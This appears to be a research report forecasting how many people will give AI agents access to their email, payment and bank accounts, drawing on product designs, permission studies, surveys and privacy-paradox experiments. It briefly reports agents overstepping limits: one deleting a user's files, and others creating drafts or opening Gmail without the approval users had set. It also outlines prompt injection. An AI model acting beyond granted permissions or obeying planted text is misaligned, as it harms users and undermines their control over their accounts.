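# Forecasting how readily people will give AI agents access to their accounts

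## What giving an agent account access means, and how to pose the forecast

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose steps and carry them out with software tools. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it if it has the right tool and access to the sender's account. Delegation means letting an agent read from or act in the user's account. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that for much of the internet's history, the person who held an account also operated it, and that delegation separates these roles. They define the right to delegate as revocable, limited in scope and "identity-preserving", meaning that the agent works as the user's representative and never becomes the account's owner. How many people will delegate matters because it limits how much agents can do for the public and determines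 how many accounts one faulty or hijacked agent could reach.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a streaming subscription. The agent searches the user's email or card statements to find out which company sends the bill. To get into the streaming account, it needs a password or a browser that is already signed in. If the company emails a login code, the agent needs the inbox again within minutes. Canceling changes the account, so permission to read it is not enough, and if the company only accepts cancellations in writing, the agent must send an email in the user's name. To check that no charge arrives next month, it must still be able to see the card account then. The task can therefore involve three accounts, with permission to act in two and access to the third that continues after the cancellation. Each permission that one user gives to one agent for one account is an access grant,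 so this task takes up to three.

### The ways in

| Way in | What the agent can reach | How long the grant lasts | How the user ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Nearly everything the user can do in that account | Until the password changes | Change the password and sign out open sessions |
| Browser already logged in | Every site where that browser has an open session | Until the sessions expire | Log out of each site |
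| Access token from a "connect your account" button | The data and actions the user approved when connecting | Until expiry or disconnection, often across many tasks | Disconnect in the agent's settings and with the account provider |
| Payment credential with a spending limit | Payments up to a set amount, often to one seller | Until the money is spent or the date passes | Cancel the credential or disconnect the wallet |
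| Agent on the user's own computer | The files and programs open to that user, including saved keys | As long as the software and its permissions remain | Withdraw file permissions or uninstall, then replace any keys it could read |

Credential sharing, or handing over a username and password, is the crudest of these methods. The service treats it as an ordinary login and cannot limit the agent to some of the owner's powers. Agent makers have reduced the risk by putting a vault between the agent and the password. Muse, a consumer agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, runs on a cloud computer with its own browser, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) it can use stored passwords without seeing them. This keeps the password from leaking through the agent, but it protects the account less, because an agent that has logged in can do whatever the login allows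 unless some other check stops it. A browser with several open sessions gives even wider access. If a user has signed in to email, a shop and a bank, whatever controls the browser can use all three.

An access token is a revocable digital key that opens part of an account without the password. The account provider usually issues it through a standard called OAuth. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user connects an account by picking the app, signing in, reviewing the requested permissions and authorising the connection. The token keeps working after the conversation ends, and eligible users can set up a task that runs every time a new Gmail message arrives.

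Payment credentials give agents the narrowest account access in common use. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how they work in Link, the consumer wallet of the payments company Stripe. The user connects an agent to the wallet through OAuth, the agent submits a request explaining the purchase, and once the user approves, Link returns either a single-use card number or a "shared payment token". At launch, every request needed the user's approval, though Stripe already planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token covers one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry window, and the agent can revoke it at any time. Other designs were made from the start for purchases in the buyer's absence. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, as the payments company Eco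 explains it, the user can sign a mandate in advance that sets a budget, the allowed payees and a range of dates.

An agent on the user's own computer is harder to restrict. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running the coding agent Claude Code, warns that the agent's own file tools have the user's privileges. Unless the user writes rules against it, those tools can open the folders that hold keys to cloud services and remote machines. Approval prompts do not isolate the agent either. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes the prompt before certain deletions as "a permission gate, not a sandbox". A local agent can therefore reach accounts that its user never meant to delegate.

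These routes overlap. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that ChatGPT can get into the same Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access key. Counting only the people who use connect buttons will therefore miss some users, and adding up all the routes will count some twice. People can also get help without granting access. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes giving the agent chosen messages instead of the whole inbox. A forecast of delegation should leave this out because it is data sharing.

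Revoking an agent's access can block future reads, but as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, information the agent has already stored needs separate controls, and a message that has reached its recipient can't be recalled.

### Depth and duration

A user can grant an agent one of three levels of access: reading only, acting after the user confirms, or acting without asking. Product settings do not match these levels exactly. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Under "allow read actions", the agent can still make changes once the user approves them. Whether it is limited to reading depends on what the user granted when connecting the account. Muse makes that choice explicit for email, where the user decides whether it may only read or also send. "Allow low-risk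 actions" falls between the second and third levels, since the agent makes small changes without asking but may have to stop before something like a purchase. A grant is best classified by how the agent may handle consequential actions, such as sending, deleting and paying.

Access also varies in duration. One-time access ends with the task, while standing access lasts between tasks until it expires or the user revokes it. The two are easy to confuse because users often give one-time approvals within a standing grant. A user who clicks "allow once" in ChatGPT has approved one action, but the connection remains. OpenAI states that changing a permission does not revoke access already granted, and that the user has to disconnect the account to end it. Muse also combines standing permissions with approval of individual actions. A separate program, Sentinel, compares each outgoing action with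 the policies the user has already authorised and, as SiliconANGLE reports, asks the user when it finds no match. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that Muse's permissions are time-limited, which many standing grants are not.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that a standing permission given for one purpose can silently broaden to cover another, and that an agent can hold it long after the user's consent has lapsed. Agents that work task by task avoid this only because their permissions reset. Even a one-time permission can allow more than the user intended. If a user wants one item and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, the user may end up with two. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a remedy in which the system checks and reserves the remaining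 quantity in a single indivisible step.

Depth of access matters most when an agent is compromised or misaligned. An agent is compromised when an outsider misleads it or takes control of it, either directly or through its provider. A common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page, message or file and the agent wrongly obeys it as an instruction. A misaligned agent acts against its user's wishes without outside interference. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) gives a mild example: Summer Yue of Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Axios mentions no attacker. The agent may have simply made a mistake, but that still counts as misalignment here because the definition depends on what the agent does, whatever the cause.

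Stein makes the link to depth explicit, noting that an agent can carry out a malicious instruction only if it has tools to act. Between November 2024 and February 2026, such tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. However, Stein measured use by downloads, 90% of which were for software development, so the trend describes programmers' agents far better than it describes agents with access to people's email.

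### How agents ask for permission

An agent's actual depth of access can differ from the depth the user chose. The best evidence comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which reviewed 21 proposed permission systems (20 papers and one open-source project) and tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. Michael and Roesner set up fresh accounts, granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, and tried the same tasks under each setting. They then revoked the permission and checked whether the agent had lost it.

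The commercial agents tended towards two extremes. Four of the five relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts, which give users control but constantly interrupt them. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people who face too many prompts start to grant more than they need to. The main alternative was an AI reviewer that approves actions on the user's behalf, with little visibility for the user. Claude sometimes used one even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". It created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. In Codex, the reviewer was an explicit setting, off by default. The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser. It opened Gmail without approval, although the chat mode needed approval to do so.

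Support for revoking access was also inconsistent. Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw a folder permission from a session. New sessions started without the earlier permissions, but reopening an old session restored them. The academic proposals did worse, with only six of the 21 clearly letting users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found missing or deceptive revocation options.

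This is a problem for surveys that measure depth by asking people. A Claude user with "Needs approval" switched on would sincerely but wrongly report that the agent always asks. The products also change quickly. In the spring of 2026 the researchers found no way to approve ChatGPT's chat-mode actions in advance, but OpenAI now offers "Always allow" for some personal accounts. A forecast that runs for several years should define depth by what the agent can do, because the labels will change.

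### Why "will people delegate?" has no single answer

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 600 use AI and 100 pay for it. A total of 120 have connected an account to an agent at some point, and 60 of them are paying subscribers.

| Question | Count | Out of | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subscribers have ever connected an account? | 60 | 100 subscribers | 60% |
| Which AI users have? | 120 | 600 AI users | 20% |
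| Which adults have? | 120 | 1,000 adults | 12% |
| Which adults had an agent use a connected account this week? | 40 | 1,000 adults | 4% |
| Which adults have an agent that can act in an email, payment or bank account? | 30 | 1,000 adults | 3% |
| Which adults have one that can do so without asking? | 6 | 1,000 adults | 0.6% |

The top and bottom answers differ by a factor of 100, even though both are true of the same people. The choice of denominator, period, account type and depth can account for most of the gap between an excited headline and a sceptical one. Company figures need particular care. Hill writes that Link has more than 200 million consumers, but that figure counts people with a wallet an agent might one day use and doesn't measure how many have connected one. Stein notes that surveys often fail to separate using a chatbot from using an agent.

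### A question that data could settle

A usable version of the question is this:

> On 31 December 2028, what share of US adults will have at least one AI agent with standing power to act in one of their own email, payment or bank accounts?

"Agent" means a system that chooses its own steps, which excludes automatic bill payment and fixed email filters. "Of their own" excludes connections that an employer's administrator manages. "Power to act" means the agent can send, delete, buy, pay or transfer, with or without confirmation. A good forecast gives a separate figure for agents that need no confirmation. "Standing" means the agent could start another task without the user signing in again. A one-time card number therefore does not count, but a lasting connection to a Link wallet does, even if the user must approve each purchase. A stored password also counts. So does a grant the user has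 forgotten, because an attacker could still use it.

Two kinds of data could together settle the matter. The first is a survey of a random sample of adults that asks people to open their agent's settings and read out what is connected, because people don't reliably remember old permissions. With 2,000 respondents and a true share of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the true share is 1%, as it might be for agents that act without asking, the margin is about 0.4 points, nearly half the share itself. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 9,500 respondents.

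The second is a count of live access tokens from the email, payment and bank providers that issued them. These records show exactly what each token permits, but they omit shared passwords, logged-in browsers and much of what local agents do. They also count grants, while the question is about people. Suppose the providers reported 30 million qualifying tokens, equal to 11% of the roughly 270 million US adults. If delegators had an average of 2.5 tokens each, there would be only 12 million of them, or 4.4% of adults. Whoever poses the question should say in advance which source will decide the answer if the two disagree. The survey is the better choice because it can cover every form of account access. The token records can then help check whether respondents understood what they agreed to.

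## What people say they would let an agent do

In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries about shopping agents. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) report in *Talk to my AI agent* that 74% would have an agent carry out a specific instruction, such as returning a pair of shoes. Only 32% would let it choose a purchase for them to approve, and 9% would let it choose and buy by itself within set limits. These figures span almost the whole range of results from other 2026 surveys.

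The report also contains a second 74% figure, the share of people who would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. This figure is no use for forecasting delegation, because someone who wouldn't give a credit card to either could still pick the agent.

### Who ran the surveys

*AI Consumer Research*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is the closest match to the three depths of access. The FCA had the polling firm Yonder survey 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts, a group that makes up 98% of UK adults. Each person saw one of five imagined services: moving money between accounts, switching financial products, managing insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing. Each service came in three versions. In the first, the AI looked at the person's accounts or documents and made suggestions. In the second, it could also act, with permission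 each time. In the third, it acted alone under rules the person had set in advance. The shares who said they would definitely or probably use these versions were 36%, 30% and 20%, respectively.

The strongest American sample is in Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 4,073 adults, some of them by phone, from a panel it recruits by selecting US households at random. Most commercial surveys use only online respondents, who may be more at ease with technology than the general public. The survey's drawback is that the interviews date from September and October 2025.

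Most of the other sponsors have something to sell. Visa (2026), which hired the Harris Poll to measure trust in AI payments, supplies card credentials made for agents. Its product chief describes them in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026). SEON, whose survey Bacudo (2026) covers in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, sells fraud prevention. Riskified, which sponsored a poll that Russell reports in *Survey*, also sells fraud prevention. FIS, which sells technology to banks, ran a survey with the research firm Kantar that Randall (2026) describes in *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*. Accenture advises brands and retailers on selling through agents. Forrester, which published *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, sells its research to companies. TechWyse's *77% of US Consumers Now Use AI to Shop*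 reports figures on spending caps from the research company Exploding Topics.

| Survey | Respondents | Question (original wording in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 5,026 UK adults with a bank account, April 2026 | "How likely would you be to use something like this" | 36% if it only advises, 30% if it acts with permission, 20% if it acts alone under preset rules |
| FCA, same survey | The same people | Willingness to give an AI "real time access to your banking and financial data" | 13% yes, 70% no, 17% don't know |
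| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, autumn 2025 | Comfort with an agent acting "without needing your approval each time" | 32% for transfers between own accounts, about 15% for credit applications |
| Accenture (Wright and colleagues) | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | Readiness to hand shopping tasks and decisions to an agent | 74% for instructed tasks, 32% for choices they approve, 9% for buying alone |
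| Visa | 2,065 US consumers, May 2026, about 1,030 for each brand | Trust in generative AI, or in a named brand, to handle payments | 23% for generative AI, 61% for Visa |
| SEON (Bacudo) | 2,026 US adults, published November 2026 | Comfort with an agent using their card for a purchase they requested | 50% uncomfortable |
| FIS (Randall) | 2,000 US adults, September 2026 | Comfort with an AI assistant doing listed money tasks | From 57% for freezing a suspicious charge to 40% for credit applications |
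| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April 2026 | Letting an agent buy and pay autonomously, even with limits set in advance | About 75% uncomfortable |
| Exploding Topics (TechWyse) | US consumers | The most they would let AI spend on its own | 31% nothing, 12% more than $100 |

Sponsorship seems to affect the choice of question more than the answers. FIS and Consumer Reports both asked about an AI that spots possible fraud and freezes the charge or account, and got similar results, 57% and 62%. SEON and Riskified sell fraud prevention and gain from worried customers, but they did not find unusual worry. Their figures, 50% and 55%, are both lower than the 64% of Americans whom Consumer Reports found uncomfortable with an agent that restocks routine products without asking for approval each time.

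A sponsor's interest is easier to see when its survey compares companies. Visa was the most trusted brand in Visa's survey. Accenture, which has brands and retailers as clients, found that people were more than twice as likely to trust agents owned by those companies as agents from AI platforms. In Forrester's survey, trust was low whichever company supplied the agent, and 46.5% of Russell's Riskified respondents trusted no company to manage purchases for them.

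### Why the answers run from 9% to 74%

How much freedom the agent has accounts for much of the range in willingness. Willingness falls as the agent gains freedom in both the Accenture and the FCA results, but far more steeply in Accenture's. The format of the questions may be part of the reason. For each stage of a purchase, Accenture asked people to pick one of four answers, from keeping the agent out to "Personal AI agent handles completely, no need for me to be involved", so they chose the level of freedom they preferred. The FCA's respondents rated every version separately, and someone who prefers to approve each step might still accept an agent that doesn't ask. The order of the FCA's versions also matters, because everyone saw the mildest first and the last may have looked extreme by comparison.

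People's willingness to use an agent depends about as much on the task as on how much autonomy the agent has. In the FCA's survey, 46% would use an AI that reviews their insurance, and 24% would use one that watches their bank accounts. With full autonomy, the share fell by nearly half for insurance, to 24%, but only by a third for an AI that moves money, to 16%. For bank accounts, the main obstacle seems to be giving the AI any access at all.

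Respondents also react to the word "access". 24% would use a service in which an AI watches their bank account, but only 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking data, which such a service needs. About 1,005 people rated the service, so the margin of error on the 24% is about 2.6 percentage points and chance cannot explain the gap. Real products tend to describe the service before asking for access, so the 13% is probably too low as a guide to what people would accept on a connection screen.

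Surveys get higher numbers when they ask whether people are comfortable with an agent than when they ask whether people would use one. Consumer Reports found that 32% of Americans were comfortable with an agent moving money between their accounts to avoid fees without asking for approval each time. In the FCA's survey, 16% of Britons said they would use an AI that moves money between their accounts under preset rules. The countries and dates differ, but the tasks are nearly the same, and someone can be comfortable with an agent doing this without wanting to use one.

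Small changes in a task's description can have as large an effect. FIS found that 40% were comfortable with an AI assistant applying for a loan or credit card. Consumer Reports asked about an agent that applies "when it decides I might need more credit", without approval each time, and only about 15% were comfortable. FIS's question, as Randall reports it, doesn't specify who decides the loan is needed or whether the assistant asks first, so many of its respondents may have pictured help with a form.

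It is hard to measure how much naming a provider affects trust, partly because Visa's 61% figure has been described in three ways that amount to different questions. The company's release states that 61% would trust Visa "to handle agentic transactions". Forestell describes the 61% as trust when Visa is "securing the transaction". PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* reports that chief executive Ryan McInerney presented it as trust in an agent that makes payments if Visa is involved. The comparison is also between a technology, generative AI, and a company whose cards many respondents have carried for years. A familiar payment company probably does reassure people, since a gap of 38 points is far too big to be noise with about 1,030 people per brand. But neither figure shows whether the user would confirm each payment, so neither can be assigned to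 a particular depth of access. The effect may be weaker among older people. In an earlier Visa survey of 2,000 US adults, 48% of Gen Z and 20% of Boomers trusted AI systems that run on a payment network, according to The Paypers' *Visa research maps consumer and business readiness for agentic commerce*.

The share of people who say they would let an agent spend their money can vary widely with the spending cap alone. In the Exploding Topics survey, 31% would allow no autonomous spending, 17% would set the limit at $20 and 21% would set it at $50. 12% would authorise more than $100 in one transaction. A headline based on this survey could therefore report that up to 69% would let AI spend their money, or that 12% would.

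### Who says yes

In these surveys, willingness varies more by age than by any other trait. In the FIS survey, 61% of adults aged 30–45 said they were ready to hand day-to-day money management to an AI assistant, compared with 33% of those aged 46–61 and 3% of those aged 70 or over. The FCA's figures for autonomous AI fall less sharply with age, from 30% of people aged 25–34 to 7% of those aged 75 and over. The trend levels off or reverses among the youngest adults. The two youngest groups are nearly level in the FIS and FCA results, and in SEON's survey 47% of Gen Z disliked the idea of an agent using their card, compared with 34% of Millennials.

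Experience with AI matters almost as much. In the FCA's survey, 69% of respondents had used AI, and 28% of those users would accept the autonomous version. Users therefore account for about 19.3 of the 20 percentage points in the overall figure (0.69 × 28). The remaining 0.7 points come from the 31% who hadn't used AI, which implies that about 2% of them would accept it, or perhaps 5% after allowing for rounding. Almost everyone who would let an AI act alone on their finances has already used AI. The FCA suggests that willingness could therefore grow with familiarity. But willing people may have taken up AI first, and the rest may stay reluctant after they start using it. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and a forecast for 2028 depends heavily on the answer.

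Financially vulnerable people, who can least afford an agent's mistakes, are more willing than average to use the FCA's autonomous version (28% against 20% overall). Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, likewise names pressure, along with AI experience, as a predictor of who is ready first. Among regular users, 51% of those who trust AI to admit what it doesn't know, or not to mislead them, would accept autonomy, compared with 21% of those who don't. More women than men were uncomfortable in SEON's survey (56% against 43%), and fewer women would use the FCA's autonomous version (17% against 24%).

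Few of the people willing to let an agent handle their money are enthusiastic about it. In the FCA's survey, 20% would use autonomous AI, with 4% saying "definitely" and 16% "probably". Consumer Reports found that 6% were very comfortable with automatic transfers and 26% were somewhat comfortable. So around 5% of people in both the UK and the US are firmly willing to let an agent handle money without asking them first.

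In three surveys, about a quarter of respondents gave a firm no. In SEON's survey, 23% said that nothing would increase their trust in agents. The FCA found that 24% said nothing would make them more likely to use AI for their finances, and Consumer Reports found that 25% said nothing would make them comfortable with agents making financial decisions. Taken at face value, these answers imply that at most about 75% of adults would ever adopt agents.

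SEON reports that 68% of US adults use an AI agent every week for a personal task, but its respondents very likely counted chatbots as agents. Rutgers' survey *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that only 72% have ever used a major AI tool of any kind. If both numbers were right, nearly everyone who had ever tried such a tool would be using an agent every week.

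### What people chose when an agent asked

These surveys all asked for opinions about agents in general. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real permission screen. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and had them train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions in which the assistant needed personal data for a task, such as booking a trip. For each item, they chose "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" or "No, never share". The first option resembles standing access and the second a one-time approval.

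Participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the items and "never share" for 10.7%. The subject made a large difference.

| Subject | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
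| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

When the assistant asked to share data with a banking tool, participants allowed three-quarters of the requests, mostly for one time only. They answered "always" 24.8% of the time, "yes, but ask me next time" 50.6%, "no, but ask me next time" 11.3% and "never" 13.2%. Email in a work setting was similar, with 27.7% "always" and 53.6% "yes, but ask me next time". These approval rates are far higher than the 13% in the FCA's survey who would give an AI real-time access to their finances. The study's participants had a specific task and a reason for each request, and they could agree to one request without agreeing to later ones.

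Forecasting delegation requires knowing how many people would grant access, but these percentages count decisions. When the assistant asked only for data it needed, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, although only about a third of their decisions were "always share". If each decision had been an independent one-in-three chance, virtually everyone would have chosen it at least once in 15 questions, so the 17.2% who never did are a real group of refusers. For everyone else, the chance of granting some standing access rises with the number of requests.

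In five of the 20 questions, the assistant mistakenly asked for unnecessary data along with what it needed. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% on the other 15 questions to 78.8% on these five, and the share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. Part of that fall may be because participants had three times as many chances to choose "always share" on the questions without mistakes. The rise in refusals can't be explained this way, because participants had fewer chances to refuse on the questions with mistakes. Mistakes made people more careful, but about three-quarters still gave the assistant at least one lasting permission on those questions.

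Participants also gave the agent data it did not need. Before deciding on permissions, they picked out the data they thought certain tasks required. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and 37.6% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't, choosing "always share" in 16.6% of cases. Only 3% of participants never overshared. They were more careful with clearly sensitive data, withholding Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases even though the task required them. How much access people grant therefore depends partly on how much the agent requests, which a general survey of willingness cannot measure.

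Wu and colleagues first asked participants about their privacy concerns and warned them with every question that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data, which should have made them more cautious. But the tasks were imaginary and careless answers had no consequences, which may have made them less so. Paid online participants may also be more relaxed about technology than the average adult. The questions were about sharing data, so "always" in the banking row does not mean that a quarter of people would let an agent make payments unasked.

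### How to read a new survey

A forecaster reading a survey result should first check which depth the question asked about. If the question doesn't specify one, the result should not go on the three-depth scale as a point estimate. The forecaster should then check whether the percentage is of all adults, online adults, AI users or shoppers, and whether it counts people or decisions. The sponsor matters mainly as a clue to which questions it chose and which result it put in the headline. The result can then be compared with the best existing figures for the same depth.

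| Depth of access | FCA, all five services | FCA, moving money | FCA, "definitely" only | Nearest figure from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 36% | 24% | 7% | 15% would share financial information with an agent (SEON) |
| Act after confirmation | 30% | 21% | 5% | 32% for purchases they approve (Accenture) |
| Act without asking | 20% | 16% | 4% | 9% for purchases (Accenture), 32% comfortable with own-account transfers (Consumer Reports) |

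MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reported in August 2026 that 69% of Americans are open to AI purchasing on their behalf. That wording leaves unclear whether the buyer approves the payment, so the figure isn't evidence that people would let an agent buy without asking. At most, it is an upper limit on the share who would let an agent buy after they confirm. The headline refers to Americans, but another figure from the same study refers to AI users, so the base needs checking. If the 69% also describes AI users, the FCA's results allow a rough estimate for all adults. The FCA found that 40% of AI users and 30% of all adults were willing to let an agent act after confirmation, which would reduce the 69% to about 52% (69 × 30/40). The study's sponsor, the marketing agency Croud, has a commercial reason to show brands that shopping is changing.

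Even the corrected figure is well above the 30% or so that the FCA and Accenture found for agents that ask first, probably because of the phrase "open to." PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* and a late-2025 poll on comfort with agents that buy, cited by Digital Transactions (2026), used similarly broad wording and both got 70%. About a quarter of adults refuse under any conditions, so a result near 70% is roughly the share who have not ruled the idea out. The starting estimate for agents that ask before acting should therefore stay near 30%.

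## Correcting stated answers by what people do

The estimate that about 30% of adults would let an agent act if it asked them first is based on what people say they would do, so it could be too low or too high. Surveys can understate how many people will grant access, because people who worry about privacy often hand over personal data anyway. They can also overstate it, because people say they will take up new products and then don't. Privacy researchers have studied the first error and market researchers the second, but a forecaster has to correct for both.

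### Experiments on the privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how much people say they care about privacy and what they do. In the experiment that popularised the term, students said which items of personal information they would give to a company. Weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked for the same items, and the students disclosed more than they had said they would. *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* (Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, 2023) cites this as evidence that even a specific intention can fail to match behaviour. Most surveys about agents also ask for specific intentions, so their results may not match behaviour either.

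*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested people's privacy choices with real money. Research assistants approached women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh and offered them a gift card for filling in a survey. Of the 349 who took part, 92.3% came back to collect a card. A $10 card kept the shopper's purchases anonymous, and a $12 card linked them to her name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

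| How the shopper met the choice | Took the $10 anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Received the $10 card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, $10 card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card, could swap | 9.7% |

Shoppers who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started with the other card. All four groups faced the same two cards, so the percentages should have been about equal if shoppers had a fixed price for privacy. The effect of the order in which the cards were described is less certain, since a gap that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time. In a further group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it, so the shoppers understood the choice.

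People should therefore be far more likely to let an agent keep access to their inbox when it comes already connected than to connect it themselves. We can't estimate how much more likely from the experiment, because two dollars and a record of purchases are small stakes compared with an email account.

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first released in 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the launch of a digital wallet. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza in return, which sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The students also had to pick a wallet from a randomly ordered list. The order affected their choice, and they often picked wallets that conflicted with their stated privacy preferences. Telling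 them more about the trade-offs did not help.

A classmate's email address is not very private, so the pizza experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat their own bank details. It is more relevant to email, because anyone who connects an inbox also gives the agent other people's messages. The experiment suggests that concern for those people won't stop many users from connecting their inboxes.

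### How well concern predicts behaviour

These experiments show that small changes can affect people's choices, but they don't measure how much privacy concern matters in everyday life. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Secinti, Baruh and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried more about privacy shared less information and did more to protect themselves, contrary to what a strict privacy paradox would predict.

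However, the link between concern and sharing is weak. *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to −0.07 for the correlation, with a midpoint of about −0.125. If half of a population were worried and half of it shared some piece of information, a correlation of −0.125 would mean that 56% of the unworried people shared it and 44% of the worried people did. A forecaster who knew only that someone was worried would therefore do little better than guess.

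Dienlin and Sun were responding to a meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020), which had declared the privacy paradox confirmed because concern had no significant direct effect on disclosure. They object that failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. They also reran the model and found errors in the figures that Yu and colleagues had used. In Yu and colleagues' data, disclosure had a small negative correlation with concern (−0.063) and a larger one with perceived risk (−0.165). A survey about agents would probably predict behaviour better if it asked people how likely they think a loss is instead of how much they care about privacy. But most of the underlying studies asked people about their own behaviour at one point in time, so the correlations don't show that worry causes people to share less.

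### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that about 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide agreed. AppsFlyer, another analytics firm, counted differently and got roughly 40%. The estimates differ too much to give a forecaster a precise rate, but most people refused by either count.

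People who say they dislike tracking mostly refuse it when the prompt has two buttons and the app must keep working if they refuse. They behave differently with cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking files. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied these banners in a field experiment. Users accepted all cookies more than half of the time, even when the design did not steer them. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many users to choose one that was easier to reach.

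Both requests are about tracking, yet most people refuse one and accept the other. This is probably partly because a banner blocks the page the visitor came for, and clicking "accept all" quickly removes it.

An agent's connection screen differs from both cases because refusing usually prevents the agent from doing the task. People who see the screen have also already chosen an agent and given it a task, so their acceptance rate should be well above the rates for Apple's prompt. Neither case is evidence of how many people will reach the screen, though.

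### What the critics would change

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that the experiments compare two different things, a general attitude to privacy and a decision to disclose particular data to a particular recipient for a particular benefit. A shopper who takes the $12 card may value privacy highly but see no harm in researchers knowing where she spends the money.

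Colnago and colleagues reply that much of this dispute is about the word "paradox". They consider the evidence for a gap between what people say and do robust, even if the gap can be explained. Forecasters can accept both positions, because they need only predict the behaviour, without deciding what it reveals about people's values. But if Solove is right, a correction measured on gift cards can't simply be applied to bank accounts. Each type of account and each depth of access needs its own correction, which should shrink as the stakes rise. The permission study by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, since its participants gave lasting permission far less often for financial data than for entertainment.

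#### Poor information

Another objection is that people can't weigh risks they know almost nothing about. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) tests whether people disclose data because they give in to temptation or because they are uncertain. The experiment offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. They could decide at once or wait a week for details about the website. Waiting cost one group a dollar, and deciding at once cost another group a dollar.

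Cofone reasoned that people who expected to be tempted would pay to lock in privacy early, as a dieter keeps junk food out of the house, and that uncertain people would pay to keep their options open. 14.4% paid to wait and 10% paid to lock in privacy. With about 120 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cofone puts more weight on another result. When deciding at once cost a dollar, the share who waited rose from 21.8% to 60.8%. But some of those who waited may have just wanted the dollar, and the 39% who gave it up to decide immediately may have wanted to be done with the question. The experiment is compatible with uncertainty as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out these other motives.

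In an experiment by Svirsky (2025), participants chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, knowing that one of the two options would give away their Facebook profile. They could press a button to find out which, instantly and for free, but 56% never did, and only 40% kept their profile private. Yet when the privacy consequences were shown upfront, people would give up nearly an hour's wages to protect the same profile. Some of the ignorance is therefore deliberate, which may also be why the extra information in Athey and colleagues' study had so little effect.

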